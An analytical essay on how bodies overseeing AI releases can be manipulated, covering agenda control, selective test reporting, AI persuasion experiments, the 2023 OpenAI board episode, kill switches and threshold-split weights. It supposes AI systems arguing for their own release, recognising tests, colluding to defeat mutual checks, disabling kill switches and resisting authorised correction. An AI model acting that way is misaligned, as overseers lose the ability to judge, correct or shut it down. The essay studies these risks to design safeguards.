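| Current plan | Proposal | Who votes for the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | (5, 0) | Ann and Ben |
| (5, 0) | (0, 4) | Ann and Carla |
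| (0, 4) | (10, 9) | Ben and Carla |

Three majority votes have produced an almost unrestricted release, which all three members like less than the original plan. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to any continuous preferences, as long as no two members' preferences coincide locally.

Real chairs have less power than this. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) point out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that a chair may not know everyone's preferences, and that members may not bother to vote for a tiny improvement. If the chair has to announce the whole agenda first and members plan ahead, the chair cannot get a plan passed that everyone likes less than the current one. Feld, Grofman and Miller also show that moving the outcome away from the centre of opinion usually takes many votes or large swings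 between proposals, especially when members' ideal points nearly balance around that centre.

Either of two simple rules would also have protected Ann, Ben and Carla. The first requires the last vote to be between the surviving proposal and the current plan, and (10, 9) would lose that vote 3–0. The second requires the body to vote on one scale at a time. The median member then decides each scale, so the result is (5, 2) whichever scale comes first. The plans that could still beat (5, 2) all change both scales at once, which this rule forbids. *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) examines voting one scale at a time.

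### When the developer writes the options

A developer that prepares the options for its own overseers has much of a chair's power, even if the final vote is between its proposal and the current plan. Suppose a scale runs from 0 (no release) to 10 (full release), the current plan is 0, and the median member favours 3. If members can amend proposals, they settle on 3. If they can only accept or reject the developer's proposal, the developer can offer 5.9, and the median member will accept because 5.9 is slightly closer to 3 than 0 is.

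Control over test results can do more damage. Suppose an unsafe system has a 30% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, and the body requires three passes. If the body names the three tests in advance, the system has a 2.7% chance of passing them all. If the developer instead runs ten tests and submits the best three genuine results, the system has a 62% chance of approval.

A governing body could therefore register each test before anyone runs it and require the developer to report every result. It could also let a small number of members, perhaps three of fifteen, add an option to the list. Independent evaluators would need to say which restricted releases are technically possible. Otherwise, the developer could dismiss any unwelcome option as unworkable.

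### Changing who votes and what they want

Someone who cannot control the options might try to change the voters. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) lists ways to bias standing (whose views count), how those views are measured and how they are combined in an AI system that follows society's aggregate values.

Designers can give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions or draw electoral districts to suit themselves. If 40 of 100 people favour a release, a designer can put 11 of these supporters into each of three districts of 20, and the supporters win three of the five districts. Baum also warns that designers may survey several ethically defensible methods and pick the one that gives the answer they wanted.

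Other manipulation happens after the rules are fixed. People can stop opponents from voting, spread disinformation or force a minority to adopt the majority's culture. In Baum's most extreme example, one country builds an AI that follows the combined values of everyone alive. A second country, which has spent its money on weapons instead, kills the first country's people, and the AI then follows the survivors' values. He adds that past genocides have had a similar effect, because without them Indigenous peoples, who tend to give more weight to nature and future generations, would be a larger share of humanity.

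Baum defines manipulation as any action that shifts the combined result in the actor's favour. This includes teaching ethics, which he thinks is usually good. A body therefore needs a standard for separating good manipulation from bad, and it cannot get that standard from the votes that people may be manipulating. For instance, a rule that counts all living adults does not itself forbid killing some of them. Baum suggests limiting what votes can decide and using a separate ethical standard for the rest. A governing body could do this by listing forbidden methods in its founding treaty and letting a court annul votes won by them. Baum's paper lists dangers but does not estimate how likely each one is.

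### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence on one of those dangers. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. The researchers randomly assigned them to an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which, or to a control group in which an AI talked about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the change in agreement compared with the control group.

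| Persuader | Number of people | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | – | About 13 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | – | About 10 |

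The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In the first two experiments, no human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Under the limits on speed and length, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied.

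In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to canvassers gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

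### AI advice in an assembly or panel

An assembly could still make an irreversible decision while the effect was strong. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to human persuaders. Suppose 40 members of an assembly of 100 favour release, and the other 60 each consult an AI that argues for it. If 48% of them switch, release gets 69 votes, enough for a two-thirds majority. With human persuaders, it would get 54 to 60 votes, enough only for a simple majority.

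That example is deliberately one-sided. Assembly members would also hear opposing witnesses and argue with one another, and the experiments tested neither. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers by text, so the effect might be smaller on people who know and trust their advisers.

Experts on a panel may be only slightly safer from AI persuasion. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. However, participants did not have to be specialists, and a specialist might catch more of the false claims.

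Because audiences could not screen out false claims, Hackenburg and colleagues think accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy the systems, through training, instructions and oversight. This is awkward for a body that oversees those same people, because a developer could decide which positions its models will argue for, and a system under review might even argue for its own release. Labelling messages as AI-generated would probably not help much, since earlier research cited in the paper found that it did not make them less persuasive.

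The experiments suggest some better safeguards. An assembly could limit its AI advisers to short, slow messages. In testing, this removed their lead over the best human persuaders, although those persuaders still moved opinion by nearly 10 points. The assembly could have models from different developers argue each side. It could also keep the transcripts and have people check the factual claims before members read them. For decisions that can wait, it could vote again several months later, but this would help only if members stopped consulting the same persuasive adviser in the meantime.

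### Can people oversee what they do not understand?

These safeguards depend on somebody being able to check an AI's claims. Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that theories of government have always relied on a rough equality of understanding between those who govern and those they govern. Rost considers a superintelligent system with limited authority over people, but people voting on whether to release such a system would have much the same difficulty checking it.

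His argument starts from three checks that overseers use to hold an institution to account. They look at what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties. With a central bank, these checks are fairly independent, so legislators who don't follow the bank's models can still see whether inflation is on target and replace the governors if it is not. But all three checks require overseers who can judge the bank's performance. If a system is far more capable than its overseers in every relevant way, they lose that ability and the checks fail together, as experts' judgments do when they all rely on the same misleading test report.

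Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning they could not follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools for examining AI systems may reveal the first kind but not make the second kind understandable.

One reply is that voters can judge the evidence, the developer and the institutions instead of the system's reasoning. They can ask whether the developer reported past incidents promptly, whether independent teams had full access, and whether earlier predictions about the system came true. Rost partly agrees. He discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do, which people can judge from the authority's record without understanding its methods. But he warns that a superintelligent system could influence the measures people use to judge it and change the world so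 much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it.

The reply is convincing as long as the evidence comes from people and instruments the system cannot influence, but it weakens as systems get better at recognising tests. Even then, members who cannot tell whether a system is safe can vote to withhold it. A body that withholds systems by default therefore needs to understand them less well than one that must prove danger before it can act, though it will also withhold some safe and useful systems.

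Rost suggests confining such a system to areas where people can check the results, and having several systems check one another. The second safeguard would fail if the systems shared a flaw or cooperated.

### A vote that lasted five days

Members may fully understand a decision and still be unable to enforce it. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. The other two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who lost his position as board chair and resigned the same day. A law firm later found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

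Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the removal, also signed it. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, which kept only one of the four directors.

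The directors had the legal authority, but the employees and Microsoft could rebuild much of the company elsewhere. The directors also told the staff little about their reasons, so a body that published its evidence might keep more support. The vote was about a person, so it is only indirect evidence of what would happen if a board blocked a release.

Employees could use the same power to enforce a vote by refusing to work on a release the governing body had forbidden. That protection would shrink as AI systems took over more of their work. MacAskill and Hadshar warn in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026) that after AGI a chief executive could outwit the board and the largest shareholders, collude with them or ignore them.

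The prospect of such power also weakens ordinary penalties. Suppose a company would gain 10 by defying a vote and faces an 80% chance of a penalty of 20. The expected penalty is 16, so the company complies. If there is also a 40% chance that the system will make the company too powerful to punish, the expected penalty falls to 9.6, which is less than the gain, so the company defies the vote.

### Kill switches and divided weights

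MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" backs its voting rule with physical controls. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Forethought says both measures are there in case the United States takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI.

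Cryptographers have a standard way to divide such a key. To let any two of three people recover it, they draw a straight line whose height at zero is the key and give each person a different point on the line. Any two people can combine their points to find the line, and so the key, but a single point reveals nothing about the key. For six of nine people, they use a curve that takes six points to determine.

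The two controls work like different voting rules. Six founders must agree to unlock the weights, but if each country can use its switch alone, any one of them can shut the project down. That is a reasonable precaution against disaster, but it could cause many unnecessary shutdowns. If each of nine countries independently had a 2% chance a year of using its switch without good reason, the chance of at least one such shutdown in any given year would be 17%.

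Dividing the weights protects them best when the model isn't running. At least with ordinary methods, the project has to decrypt a model to run it, and a country that seized a data centre while the model was running might copy the weights. It could also use the seized chips to train another model. Forethought proposes dividing the weights only "if technically feasible". The switches would also have to survive attempts by the host country, or by the AI itself, to disable them.

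### Could the winner ignore every vote?

MacAskill and Hadshar give the strongest reason to doubt that any vote would be obeyed. The first project to build AGI would decide whose instructions the system followed. If the AGI improved itself very quickly, the project could gain an enormous lead over everyone else. The project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army or disarm its rivals without bloodshed, and from then on it would share power only if it chose to.

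The argument depends on how fast AI improves and how concentrated the improvement is. If progress is slower or several groups have similar systems, others have time to respond. A government starts out far stronger than a company and could take it over. Other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment unless the leading country shared its model weights. But these threats work only if governments notice the danger in time, and threatening war is itself dangerous.

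MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a project run by several democratic countries. In their simplified model, each leader has a 20% chance of wanting to rule autocratically. If four leaders would have to cooperate to seize power, the chance that all four want to is $0.2^4$, or 0.16%. The calculation assumes that their ambitions are independent and that no leader can seize the system alone, but a leader whose country has most of the votes and half the data centres might be able to.

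A reader of their article objected that nobody has tested democratic government in conditions where elected leaders could gain so much power so quickly. The reader proposed training AI across many small computers with different owners, so that no single group could control it. That would make it harder to seize power, but also harder to enforce a pause, because there would be no small set of data centres to shut down.

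Developers could also train the system to refuse illegitimate orders. Forethought's draft treaty would limit the system's values to prevent loyalty to any single country or person. A system that reliably obeyed the governing body's votes would be a stronger safeguard than any promise from its owners. But if its training had gone wrong, a system that refused unauthorised changes might also resist an authorised correction. The founders would therefore have to verify its loyalty before it became powerful enough to deceive them.
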